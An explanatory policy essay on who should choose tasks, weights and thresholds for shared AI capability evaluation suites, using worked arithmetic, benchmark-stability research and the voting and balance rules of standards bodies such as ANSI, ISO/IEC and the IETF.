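# Who should decide which tasks count in shared AI capability evaluations

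## What shared evaluation suites are and who runs them now

A shared evaluation suite is a set of tasks that several developers, evaluators or governments use to score many AI models, mostly to compare them. Researchers built the early suites to follow progress in their own field, where a badly chosen task did little harm beyond producing a misleading graph. A bad task matters more once a score has legal consequences. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body that would pick benchmarks and set thresholds on them. A model that met the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class" and would eventually have to pass the body's assessment before its developer could deploy it in the US market.

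### From a task to a threshold

A task is one job for a model, together with the environment the model works in and the rule for scoring the outcome. In a simple cybersecurity task, for example, an evaluator sets up a practice server, gives the model some tools and tells it to break in. The model scores one point if it reports a password stored on the server and zero otherwise.

Suppose a small suite has ten tasks of this sort, six routine and four hard, and a model solves five of the routine tasks and one of the hard ones. If every task counts equally, the model's aggregate score (the single number that summarizes its results on the suite) is 60%. A threshold is a score at which a legal duty or classification begins. If the threshold is 60%, the rules apply to this model.

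Changing the suite can change the same model's score. If each hard task counts double, the model has 5 + 2 = 7 points out of a possible 6 + 8 = 14, or 50%. If the suite's owner instead drops two routine tasks because every recent model solves them, the model has 4 points out of 8, also 50%. In both cases the rules no longer apply to the model, although it is as good at breaking into servers as it was before.

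The usual word for a published set of tasks with its scoring method is "benchmark". *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) uses a similar definition, in which one or more datasets and a metric together represent some task or ability. A shared suite can be one benchmark or several.

### Five powers over a suite

Somebody made at least five decisions in the server example, and it need not have been the same somebody each time.

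1. Choosing what to measure. Before anyone writes a task, someone decides that the suite is about breaking into servers and not, say, about defending them. Many owners do this carelessly. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half had a contested definition of the thing they were meant to measure, or no definition at all.
2. Admitting tasks. Someone accepts or rejects each item and vouches for its answer. Aspen Digital, a policy programme that published a primer on benchmarks in 2025, gives an example of this going wrong: in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular set of graduate-level questions, researchers found wrong or unsupportable answers in about 30% of the biology and chemistry items. The primer traces the errors to the way the organisers reviewed questions.
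3. Weighting tasks. A plain average is a choice too, since it gives the most influence to whichever topic happens to have the most items.
4. Retiring tasks, because they are faulty, because models have seen them in training, or because they no longer tell the best models apart.
5. Setting the threshold.

A chemist can tell whether the answer to a chemistry question is right, but has no special authority on where a legal duty should begin. That decision calls for a different kind of competence, because it depends on how much harm would follow from missing a dangerous model and how much burden would follow from applying the duty to a harmless one.

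The powers also overlap. In the example, dropping two easy tasks had the same effect on the model's legal position as raising the threshold would have. A legislature that sets the threshold but lets a committee choose the tasks therefore has less control than it may think, unless it ties the threshold to a particular version of the suite or has someone recalculate it whenever the tasks change.

### How a suite differs from a written technical standard

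A written standard for an electrical plug gives dimensions and tolerances, and it is meant for every manufacturer to study. Manufacturers who follow it make plugs that fit. A standard can also stay the same for years, since the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reviews its standards about every five years and leaves many unchanged.

A capability evaluation becomes less useful when developers study it too closely. Contamination occurs when a task or its answer gets into a model's training data, so a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. Branford and Kraft describe a suspicion that developers chasing high scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, get much the same effect without copying test items, by choosing training examples that closely resemble them. The standard defence is the held-out task, which the owner keeps secret. But secrecy also makes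 it harder for outsiders to check tasks for errors. They could find the errors in Humanity's Last Exam only by reading the questions.

Suites also go out of date quickly. Once the best models all score near the top, a suite is saturated and can't rank them any more. New models can follow each other closely. The Chinese company Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Hassabis suggests updating the tests perhaps every quarter to begin with and replacing the saturated ones. Quarterly updates would be roughly twenty times as frequent as ISO's reviews.

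### Who holds the powers today

Humanity's Last Exam is a research team's project, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. The organisers defined the subject, collected questions from a large group of contributors, and accepted the ones used. They set no legal threshold, but they wrote that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions, and a regulator could easily use that statement to set one.

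Private companies divide the work of choosing and writing tasks in different ways. Artificial Analysis, which tests models commercially, publishes an Intelligence Index that averages results from several benchmarks, most of them created by other groups. It decides which benchmarks to include, how much each one counts and when to replace one, but people elsewhere wrote and checked most of the individual tasks. According to the website Liora, Google DeepMind first drew up a list of mental abilities to measure, then ran a contest on the data-science platform Kaggle in March and April 2026 in which outside researchers wrote tests for five of them, including learning and attention.

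MLCommons, whose members include technology companies and universities, is the clearest example of an industry consortium that runs a shared evaluation suite. Its AILuminate suite scores how chatbots respond to hazardous requests, so it tests safety behaviour more than capability. MLCommons chooses the hazard categories and prompts, and sets the cut-offs that convert scores into grades. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, publishes guidance on capability assessments, but each developer specifies in its own safety framework which capabilities would pose intolerable risk without safeguards.

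Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, built FrontierMath by paying expert mathematicians to write very hard problems. Epoch formally held every power over the suite except that of setting a legal threshold, which nobody had done. But OpenAI funded the work, and Branford and Kraft recount that the two organisations agreed to keep the partnership quiet until OpenAI released its o3 model, which it had promoted partly on its FrontierMath score. OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. This conflict of interest doesn't establish that OpenAI trained on them, so Branford and Kraft go too far in calling it a scandal that invalidates the very idea of evaluation. It does suggest that a list of who formally holds the five powers is incomplete without a note of who pays.

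Governments are the newest owners of shared evaluation suites. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. The process includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model is covered after consulting other officials. Developers take part voluntarily, and under its own terms the order cannot be read as a licensing scheme.

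The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one official both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch errors. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres as independent assessors while leaving the final decision with the agencies. The order clearly lets the NSA director set the threshold, but it is slightly ambiguous about who decides whether each model meets it. The federation reads it as giving the director that decision too. On either reading, nobody outside government helps decide which tasks are added or retired.

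It is hard to check whether the finished scheme works that way. The administration completed its testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Later in the autumn, the administration declined to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

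### The US centre formerly known as CAISI

The civilian testing centre in the US Commerce Department has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name matches President Trump's order to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects at NASA. Documents from before the latest change, including some only a few months old, call the centre CAISI.

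CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* describes it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. It signs voluntary agreements with developers, assesses foreign models, helps industry write voluntary standards and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, especially cyber, biological and chemical ones. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for evaluations before release, as NIST reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

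CAISSI can choose tasks for its own tests, but it doesn't set the threshold in the executive order, under which NIST's director is only one of the officials the lead agencies consult. Its independence is also in doubt. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan for three of its senior officials to report to two White House officials. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that the centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Some people quoted in the story fear political interference with findings, while others expect that closeness to the president will bring the centre more influence and money. The claim about publishing needs qualifying, because NIST's list of the centre's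 output includes an assessment of GLM-5.3 and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, which is open for comment until February 2027.

### What the government institutes agreed in July 2026

CAISSI is also the American member of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They met in Seoul in July 2026 as they completed their first best-practice guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

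The guide covers task selection for evaluators choosing among existing benchmarks. It recommends that they define what they want to measure before they choose, explain clearly why the tasks and metrics are suitable, and inspect individual items where they can. They should also check that the difficulty suits the purpose and that a benchmark for frontier models isn't saturated, and consider the risk of contamination, which a benchmark's owner can reduce by keeping questions or answers private. The guide also recommends numbering versions, and changing the first digit after a significant redesign, so that anyone can trace a score to the exact version of the suite that produced it.

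The guide warns that automatic scoring favours abilities a machine can easily mark, so a suite may drift towards those and away from what its users care about. This bears directly on who should choose the tasks. The network's answer to this drift is to make automation an explicit decision and to check automatic scores against human judgement on a sample.

NAAIMES doesn't cover how to build an evaluation or interpret the results, so it leaves most of the admission question and nearly all of the threshold question unanswered. It also excludes tests of AI agents, which use tools to work through long jobs, although many of its practices apply to them. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists agents as a priority for the network's next round. NAAIMES does not name a body that should decide on tasks for a shared suite, or give a procedure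 for someone who thinks a task is wrong. That is a fair limit for a guide aimed at third-party evaluators, but ten governmental members have therefore agreed on how to choose a benchmark well without yet agreeing on who should choose it.

Standards bodies, such as ISO or the engineers' association IEEE, write agreed technical rules through a published procedure, and they have long experience with that second problem. The companies that must follow a rule often employ most of the people who understand the subject, so a standards body can neither exclude them nor let them write the rule alone. AI testing has the same problem. Hassabis expects most of his proposed body's money to come from industry, and its first tests to come out of consultation with the labs it would classify. Standards bodies have detailed rules for handling this, covering seats, votes, objections and appeals, but they wrote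 them for documents that everyone may read and that can wait a year or more for agreement.

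## How much the choice of tasks changes the result

Rules about seats, votes and appeals are worth having only if the choice of tasks can change a result that somebody cares about. The choice changed the result in the server example, and the same arithmetic applies to a suite of any size.

### Four added tasks

Suppose a suite has n tasks and a model's mean score on them is m. The deciding body adds k tasks, on which the same model's mean score is s. The new mean is (nm + ks)/(n + k), so the mean shifts by

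k(s − m)/(n + k).

Adding tasks to an evaluation suite changes a model's overall score a lot when the model does much better or worse on the new tasks than on the old ones and the new tasks make up a large share of the enlarged suite.

If special rules apply to any model that scores at least 60% on a suite of 20 tasks, they apply to model A, which passes 12 tasks, but not to model B, which passes 11 and scores 55%. If the deciding body then adds four tasks that B passes and A fails, A's score falls 10 points to 50% (12 of 24) and B's rises 7.5 points to 62.5% (15 of 24). The rules now apply to B instead of A, although neither model has changed. Adding three such tasks would have been enough to cause this switch.

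B's developer now has to pay for an assessment and perhaps delay a release, while A's developer doesn't. If A was in fact the more dangerous model, the people it might harm are also worse off. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, because all four tasks may be good ones.

The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that five chosen models all failed. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) object that this unfairly penalises those five and favours any newer model. They compare it to testing two equally able models only on tasks that one happens to solve and the other fails. The filter keeps easy questions out of a hard exam, but it also makes the five models' scores a poor guide to how far behind newer models they are.

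### Weights, groups and rankings

Changing the weights can have the same result, because doubling a task's weight is equivalent to adding a copy of it. If four of the original 20 tasks are ones that B passes and A fails, counting those four double again gives A 50% and B 62.5%.

The committee could change the result less conspicuously by grouping the tasks. If it put the four tasks in their own topic, averaged the scores within each topic and then averaged the two topic scores, each of the four would count four times as much as each of the other 16.

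| Treatment of the same 20 tasks | Model A | Model B | Model the rules apply to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task counts equally | 60% | 55% | A |
| The four tasks count double | 50% | 62.5% | B |
| The four tasks form one of two equal topics | 37.5% | 71.9% | B |

Some suites rank models by win rate, which is how often a model beats each of the others across the tasks. Under this method, even the order of two models can depend on which other models are included. Suppose A beats B on three of five tasks, so A leads. Then a third model, C, is added, which comes last on the three tasks that A wins and between B and A on the other two. A now has six wins out of ten, three against B and three against C. B has seven, two against A and five against C. B now leads, although A and B perform just as they did before.

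This also happens with real models. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) combined models' ranks for accuracy, speed and length of output on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. In world history, Claude-3-Opus ranked third and GPT-3.5 fifth among 15 models. Adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, put GPT-3.5 ahead of Claude-3-Opus. The paper found reversals of this kind in 44 of the 57 subjects.

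A fixed threshold on a plain average avoids this problem, because no other model's score enters the calculation. A rule that covered "the five highest-ranked models" could have the same problem.

### The benchmark lottery

Much of this thinking goes back to *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021), which took the scores of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks, and recalculated the ranking for every possible subset of tasks. The 70 possible subsets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different rankings of the top three. Many of the models were variants of similar designs, so small gaps in score probably account for some of the reshuffling.

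The team also found that two tasks in a suite of 19 image tasks used the same pictures, which gave those pictures hidden extra weight in the average. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, require a model to compare two or more pieces of text, which the team noted suits some designs better than others. Researchers had to do well on GLUE to publish, so its makers' choice of tasks also influenced which designs people developed.

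Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, gave the problem a theory. They treated tasks as voters and models as candidates, which let them apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. It concerns methods that use only the order of the models on each task. One would like such a method to meet three conditions:

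- if every task puts X above Y, the overall ranking does too;
- no single task dictates the overall ranking;
- the order of X and Y depends only on how the tasks order those two.

With three or more models, no method can guarantee all of these for every possible pattern of results. Win rate fails the last one.

Averages of scores fall outside the theorem, so Zhang and Hardt measured their stability directly. They replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which should narrow the gaps between models on that task without changing their order. This is mathematically the same as giving the task less weight. They then searched for the combination of changes that disturbed the overall ranking most. Across seven suites and some reference cases, the ranking's sensitivity to these changes correlated almost perfectly (0.96) with diversity, meaning how much the order of the models differs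 from task to task. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, one of the most diverse suites, some model on a list of 100 could move about 45 places even when no task could count more than twice as much as another.

The correlation was weaker, at 0.61, for eleven suites that used win rates. These are all worst cases found by computer search. Most committees don't choose weights to change the results as much as possible, though a member with a product to protect might.

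### What later studies found

Ordinary changes to the mix of tasks have smaller effects, though still large enough to matter near a threshold. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) merged 54 benchmarks into one pool, labelled the questions by subject and tested 15 openly available models. It drew 100 suites of 1,000 questions under each of four recipes. A model's average accuracy varied between recipes by 3.4 percentage points in English and 5.0 in Korean. Almost 30% of model pairs swapped order between science questions and questions on art and sports.

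The method of combining scores also affects how many tasks a developer must cheat on to reach first place. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) considers a developer that trains a model on a suite's own test data. On a suite of 24 tasks, the typical model would need training on 13 to come first under a plain average, but on 22 under win rate. Win rate is therefore the hardest method to rig in this way, but it is also the most exposed to irrelevant entrants, so a deciding body has to choose which weakness to accept.

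In other studies, the rankings hardly changed. *Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive* (2026) tested how well models add logging statements to software. The same two models came first and second under every weighting the researchers tried, while some models below them changed places. *DashArena* (2026) scores eight models on 120 tasks in building data dashboards. Giving each topic equal weight swapped only two models, whose scores were too close to separate, and leaving out any one topic moved no model by more than two places.

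*Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes ImageNot, a dataset that researchers made as different as they could from the ImageNet collection while matching its size and number of categories. Popular image recognition models ranked in exactly the same order on both.

A clear leader will therefore usually stay ahead if the tasks change, while models with similar scores may change order. This is only partly reassuring for a regulator, because a threshold meant to pick out the most capable models will often have several models close to it.

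### Whether a task measures what its name suggests

A score can be stable and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability the suite is named for. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality.

Branford and Kraft describe the steps in building a sound test. The starting point is a loose idea, such as "hacking ability", that people understand differently. Someone has to turn it into one definition for a stated purpose, perhaps "can get a password from a poorly protected server without human help", before anyone can write tasks and check them against the definition. If a model finds the password but scores zero because it reports it in the wrong format, the task is partly a test of formatting.

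*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) made a broader version of this complaint, criticising the habit of treating a few influential benchmarks as measures of general ability. The best evidence on how common the problem is comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the review of 445 benchmarks mentioned earlier. The reviewers filtered 46,114 papers from six leading conferences by keyword and with a language model. Then 29 experts read the remaining papers and answered a fixed list of questions about each benchmark.

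The experts also found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their items from readily available data, and another 27% took some. The review illustrates the risk with questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners will have picked numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score is weak evidence that a model can handle large ones. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53% offered any evidence of construct validity.

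These figures are uncertain because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The review also covers conference papers up to 2024, so it provides little evidence about the suites that governments and companies keep private. And a paper that offers no evidence of validity may still describe a valid test. Branford and Kraft conclude that the lack of validity, or of evidence for it, makes many benchmarks "largely useless", which is more than the review can support. For a suite with legal consequences, though, missing evidence is a serious fault in itself, because a company subject to the rules can fairly ask what its score means.

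Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reached similar conclusions from about 100 critical studies. They found those studies by following citations from well-known critiques, so their review is useful for identifying faults but not for estimating how common they are.

Even the wording of a question can change the result. *Position* (2025) tested seven small open models on natural rewordings of the questions in eight benchmarks. Accuracy on the original wording differed systematically from average accuracy across the rewordings; it was higher for some models and lower for others. On individual questions, the result for one wording typically differed from the average by 10 to 50 percentage points.

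### Does a large suite average these choices away?

Defenders of large suites reasonably reply that with enough tasks, no single choice matters much. Sampling theory supports them if evaluators draw tasks at random from an agreed population. If a model can solve 60% of that population, the standard error of its score (roughly the typical distance between the score and 60%) is √(0.6 × 0.4/n), where n is the number of tasks drawn. That is 11 percentage points with 20 tasks and one point with 2,400. Two committees that each drew 2,400 tasks would get nearly the same score, and changing four of the tasks would barely affect it.

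The tasks also have to be independent. A suite of 200 tasks might consist of 20 practice servers with ten small variations each. If results on variations of the same server have a correlation of 0.5, the usual correction for clustered samples divides 200 by 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5, so the suite gives about as much information as 36 independent tasks.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, tested the reply on AI agents. An agent is a model plus a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and turns its output into actions. The team analysed nine benchmarks in detail and estimated how reliably each one ranks the underlying models, on a scale from 0 to 1. In simplified form,

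reliability = M / (M + T/n + S/a + R/(na)).

M stands for lasting differences between models, T for how much their relative performance depends on the task, S for how much it depends on the scaffold, and R for everything else. The number of tasks is n, and the number of scaffolds is a. As n grows, T/n and R/(na) shrink towards zero, but S/a does not change. With the scaffolds in the data, even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised reliability by less than 0.10 on every benchmark. On one web-browsing test, it would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153.

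Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks raised projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75, a much larger gain than came from adding more tasks. This is compatible with Zhang and Hardt's finding because the two teams asked different questions. Hardy and colleagues asked whether a ranking would hold up with new tasks, benchmarks and scaffolds of the same general kind. Zhang and Hardt asked how far a person could shift a ranking by changing the weights. A varied suite gives a better estimate of all-round ability, but it also lets whoever sets the weights change the ranking more.

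Hardy and colleagues found that scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark, and a legal threshold normally depends on a score. Some evaluators save money by cutting a large suite down to the hundred or so items that best separate models. According to *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026), results on those items depend most on the test set-up, so the short version is less stable than the original.

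The reply fails most clearly for the suites that regulators are likely to want. A realistic exercise in breaking into a company's network is slow and expensive to build, so a suite might contain only ten. Each exercise then makes up ten percentage points of the score, and a model that solves 60% of such exercises would have a standard error of about 15 points.

Even unlimited money wouldn't settle a disagreement about which population of tasks a suite should represent. Suppose a model solves 75% of attacks on websites and 35% of attacks on industrial equipment. One group of experts wants four-fifths of the suite to be website attacks because they are more common. Another wants an even split because attacks on equipment do more harm. The model scores 67% on the first suite and 55% on the second, so the choice of suite determines whether it reaches a 60% threshold. Adding tasks would make both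 scores more precise, but someone would still have to choose the mix.

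## Who sits on the deciding body and how votes are counted

Limiting developers to a third of the seats on a deciding body may not restrain their power much, depending on how the body counts votes. If a new task needs two-thirds approval, a third of the seats is almost enough to block any task the developers dislike.

### The American rules on seats

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits organisations that write voluntary US standards. Its *Essential Requirements* (ANSI, 2025) sets out the minimum conditions they must meet. Anyone with a direct and material interest may take part. Accredited organisations can't set undue financial barriers, make voting rights depend on membership of any organisation, or unreasonably restrict those rights to people with technical qualifications.

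The group that votes should also have a balance of interests. The standards body checks this by sorting voting members into interest categories, and it must consider at least three: producers, users and general interest. General interest is only for people who fit no other category. ANSI suggests further categories, including consumers, labour, insurers, regulators and testing laboratories.

Historically, a body has counted as balanced if no category holds more than one-third of the seats when the standard concerns safety, or a majority when it does not. On a body of 21, the limit is seven seats for safety standards and ten for others. A suite meant to detect dangerous capabilities can reasonably be considered a safety standard, so one-third is the natural starting point.

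ANSI's balance requirement is less strict than the fractions suggest. ANSI says a standards body "should" be balanced, and one that isn't must try to recruit from the missing groups. ANSI can also approve a different formula. A separate rule forbids any category, organisation or person from dominating the process, through numbers or other influence, to the point that other views don't get a fair hearing.

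NIST, which houses the US testing centre, is an accredited standards body for some information technology, including fingerprint and other biometric data. Its *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025) cap each category of member at 50% and list five categories: vendors, consultants and researchers, practitioners such as forensic examiners, agencies that own biometric systems, and general interest. An earlier edition grouped practitioners and system owners as "users". There were probably good reasons to separate them, but splitting a category can also let one group get around a cap. If an AI suite put developers of closed models and developers of open models in separate categories, developers could hold 14 of 21 seats without breaking a one-third limit on each category. ANSI therefore prohibits standards bodies from creating categories to avoid the balance requirement.

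### Three ways of counting

ANSI lets each standards body propose its own voting rule. In ANSI's example rule, a majority of the members must cast a vote, and abstentions count as votes cast. At least two-thirds of those voting, excluding abstentions, must then approve.

Taken literally, this lets very few people approve a proposal. Suppose 11 of 21 members return their ballots, and eight abstain, two approve and one objects. The proposal passes with two approvals. NIST avoids this by also requiring approval from a majority of the voting list, not counting members who abstain. In this case that leaves 13 members, so the proposal would need seven approvals.

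ISO and its sister organisation for electrical standards, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), give votes to national standards bodies and not to companies or experts. A country can join a technical committee as a participating member, which obliges it to vote. Under the directives of ISO/IEC (2026), a draft standard passes if it meets two conditions:

- at least two-thirds of the votes cast by the committee's participating members are in favour;
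- no more than one-quarter of all the votes cast are against.

Countries that took no part in writing the draft may also vote, and ISO points out that their votes count towards the second condition. The countries that wrote it therefore can't pass a standard despite wide opposition from the rest. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments don't count under either condition.

A draft can fail under this rule and pass later. According to Quality Digest, the draft of ISO/IEC 29500, an office file format that began at Microsoft, failed in September 2007. Delegates met to go through the comments, and countries then had 30 days to change their votes. In the final count, 75% of the participating members voted in favour, and 14% of all votes were negative.

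The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, tries not to vote. It has participants but no members, so it would be hard to say who had a vote. Instead, it relies on what it calls rough consensus. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains this as a way of dealing with objections instead of counting supporters. The chair of a working group asks who can't live with a proposal, and why. The group then either changes the proposal or explains why the objection doesn't justify a change. Once the chair judges that the group has properly considered every objection, the work can go ahead even if some objectors remain unhappy, though they can appeal.

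Resnick gives two examples whose outcomes would look odd under any voting rule. In one, 100 people support a protocol and five warn that it will congest the network. If nobody addresses the warning, there is no consensus. In the other, five experts support a design, and a disappointed participant recruits 100 people, mostly colleagues, to repeat an objection that the group has already answered. If the chair asks the newcomers whether they have anything to add and they don't reply, the chair may declare rough consensus for the experts' design.

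Resnick was describing principles, not binding procedure. IETF groups use hums to test opinion in a room informally, and he complained that they were increasingly treating hums as votes.

### A ballot on 21 seats

A deciding body with 21 members, seven of whom work for developers, meets ANSI's one-third criterion exactly. If those seven oppose a new task and the other 14 approve it, the task passes under ANSI's example rule, because 14 of 21 is exactly two-thirds.

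If one of the 14 abstains, perhaps because she helped write the task, it gets 13 approvals out of 20 votes, or 65%, and fails. It also fails if one of the 14 sides with the developers, since 13 of 21 is 62%. The developers can therefore block any task they all oppose if just one other member votes with them or abstains.

The ISO/IEC fractions make blocking easier still. A quarter of 21 is 5.25, so the body can overrule five opponents but not six. (In a real ISO/IEC vote the two fractions apply to different groups of countries. On a single committee where everyone's vote counts in both, the two-thirds condition adds nothing, because a proposal with no more than a quarter against it already has three-quarters in favour.)

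The table shows how many other members would have to abstain before a united group of developers could block a task that none of the others oppose.

| Developers' seats out of 21 | Abstentions needed if two-thirds must approve | Abstentions needed if no more than one-quarter may oppose |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | 10 | 6 |

A one-third cap thus leaves developers with a veto, but it stops them from passing anything by themselves, since they would need seven more votes. To remove the veto, the body would have to give them fewer seats or lower the share of approvals a task needs. Five seats under the two-thirds rule would be fairly safe, unless the other members often abstain.

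A developers' veto can be useful when their objection is correct, because they may be the only people who have run a strong model on a task often enough to notice that the model can pass by exploiting a bug in the practice server. Ideally, the rule would give weight to this objection but not to a bare refusal. Requiring reasons, as NIST and ISO/IEC do, helps less than it seems to, because a company with expert staff can always supply some. In votes on whether to start a new project, ISO/IEC even forbid the committee's secretariat from judging whether a country's reasons are valid.

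Rough consensus is better suited to this problem. If the seven developers report a bug and nobody can show that they are mistaken, the task is rejected even with 14 supporters. If an evaluator reruns the task and finds no bug, it goes ahead however many people objected. But the method gives a lot of power to the chair, who needs enough technical knowledge to judge the answer and enough independence to rule against the companies. IETF standards are also voluntary, so engineers can ignore a bad one, whereas developers could not ignore a suite that decided their legal position.

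Rough consensus also works poorly when the disagreement isn't technical. The experts who disagreed about how many tasks should involve industrial equipment could answer each other's objections for months without agreeing, because they differ over how much weight to give to rare but serious harm. Voting seems more honest for that sort of question.

### Why standards bodies disagree about quotas

ANSI's fractions are only one version of balance. Baron, Contreras and Larouche (2021), in *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations*, find that balance has no generally accepted definition and that practice varies, sometimes dramatically. In one of the earliest rules, from 1898, the International Association for Testing Materials wanted its technical committees split almost equally between producers and consumers. The early standards bodies could not legally enforce their standards,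 so they needed both producers and consumers to want to use them.

According to Contreras (2019), in *Understanding "Balance" Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations*, the US standards body ASTM International still requires users, consumers and general-interest members together to have at least as many votes as producers before a standard can go to a ballot. On a body of 21, this rule would allow up to ten producers. Some other organisations require a minimum number of votes from each category. This protects small groups, but it can also give each of them a veto. If approval required a majority within each category, two members of a three-seat category could block a task.

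ISO has moved away from numerical balance. In 1994 its joint guide with the IEC recommended that national standards bodies provide balanced representation of producers, buyers, consumers and others. The 2019 edition recommends only the opportunity for a balance. Baron and colleagues report that in the same year ISO told its national members that "quotas shall not be used", because technical fields differ too much for a general rule. ISO still wants its members to attempt balance and to guard against dominance by any one group. The principle of balance therefore has wide support, but there is little agreement on how to apply it. In a survey that Baron and colleagues cite, 89% of respondents thought standards bodies should ensure balance when considering a significant policy change.

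Contreras lists several reasons to doubt quotas. In the 1970s the law professor Robert Hamilton observed ASTM and found that its voting committees kept to the quotas, but smaller working groups, drawn largely from industry, did much of the detailed writing. The Federal Trade Commission made the same point in 1983 and added that standards bodies often put people in the wrong category. Large, scattered groups such as consumers are hard to recruit and may lack the money or knowledge to take part properly. A quota can also give a tiny group as many votes as a large or technically important one.

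The point about working groups applies strongly to AI suites, because a committee of 21 can vote only on the tasks that reach it, and somebody else will usually have written them, tested them on models and discarded many. A similar complaint arose in 2015 at the engineers' association IEEE, where opponents of a new patent policy said the small committee that drafted it had left them out, although several boards later approved the policy. Hamilton thought quotas on working groups were impractical, but the people running an AI suite could at least record who wrote each task and who rejected the ones that never reached a vote.

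These problems make a quota a weak safeguard on its own, but they don't justify going without one. Without a cap, a body could end up with 15 developers just because developers can afford to send people. Baron and colleagues also write mostly about standards that make products work together. A capability suite is closer to a measurement standard, and they note that governments have traditionally developed those.

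### Which categories an AI suite needs

ANSI's three categories don't fit an AI suite very well. Developers produce the models, but evaluators produce the test results, and the users could be the companies that deploy the models, the officials who rely on the scores, or both. Six categories would cover most of the people with a stake: developers, evaluators, deployers, domain scientists, the affected public and governments.

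Evaluators need a category of their own because their interests differ from those of the companies they test. In 2018 NSS Labs, a company that tests security software, sued the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization and several of its members. It alleged that the organisation's members were mainly security companies, with only a few testers, and that they had colluded on standards that disadvantaged some testers. The US Justice Department argued in 2019 that the organisation might lack the balance of interests that a standards body legally needs to qualify for protection from some antitrust claims. Evaluators aren't neutral either, because they may want the suite to include tasks they already sell, and many depend on developers for contracts or early access to models.

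Deployers, such as a hospital or bank that builds a service on someone else's model, know which jobs people give to models. But they are also the developers' customers and may, like them, want light rules. Domain scientists, such as virologists or network security specialists, can tell whether a task resembles the dangerous activity it is meant to represent.

Members of the public can contribute more on what the suite should measure and how much each harm should count than on whether a practice server works properly. Training slides from ANSI (2025) list insight into acceptable levels of risk among the benefits of having consumers on a committee. The slides advise standards bodies to write to consumers about the parts of a standard that would interest them, and to explain the process. Some standards bodies pay consumers to take part. ANSI doesn't require this, but it has a fund to help. Whoever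 runs an AI suite would probably have to pay public members, since reading technical tasks every few months is real work.

Governments are awkward members, because an official who sets the threshold and also votes on tasks holds two powers that would check each other if different people held them. It might suit such an official to attend meetings and comment without voting, as certain outside organisations do on ISO/IEC committees, which must treat their comments like those of national members. Officials from other agencies could vote as usual.

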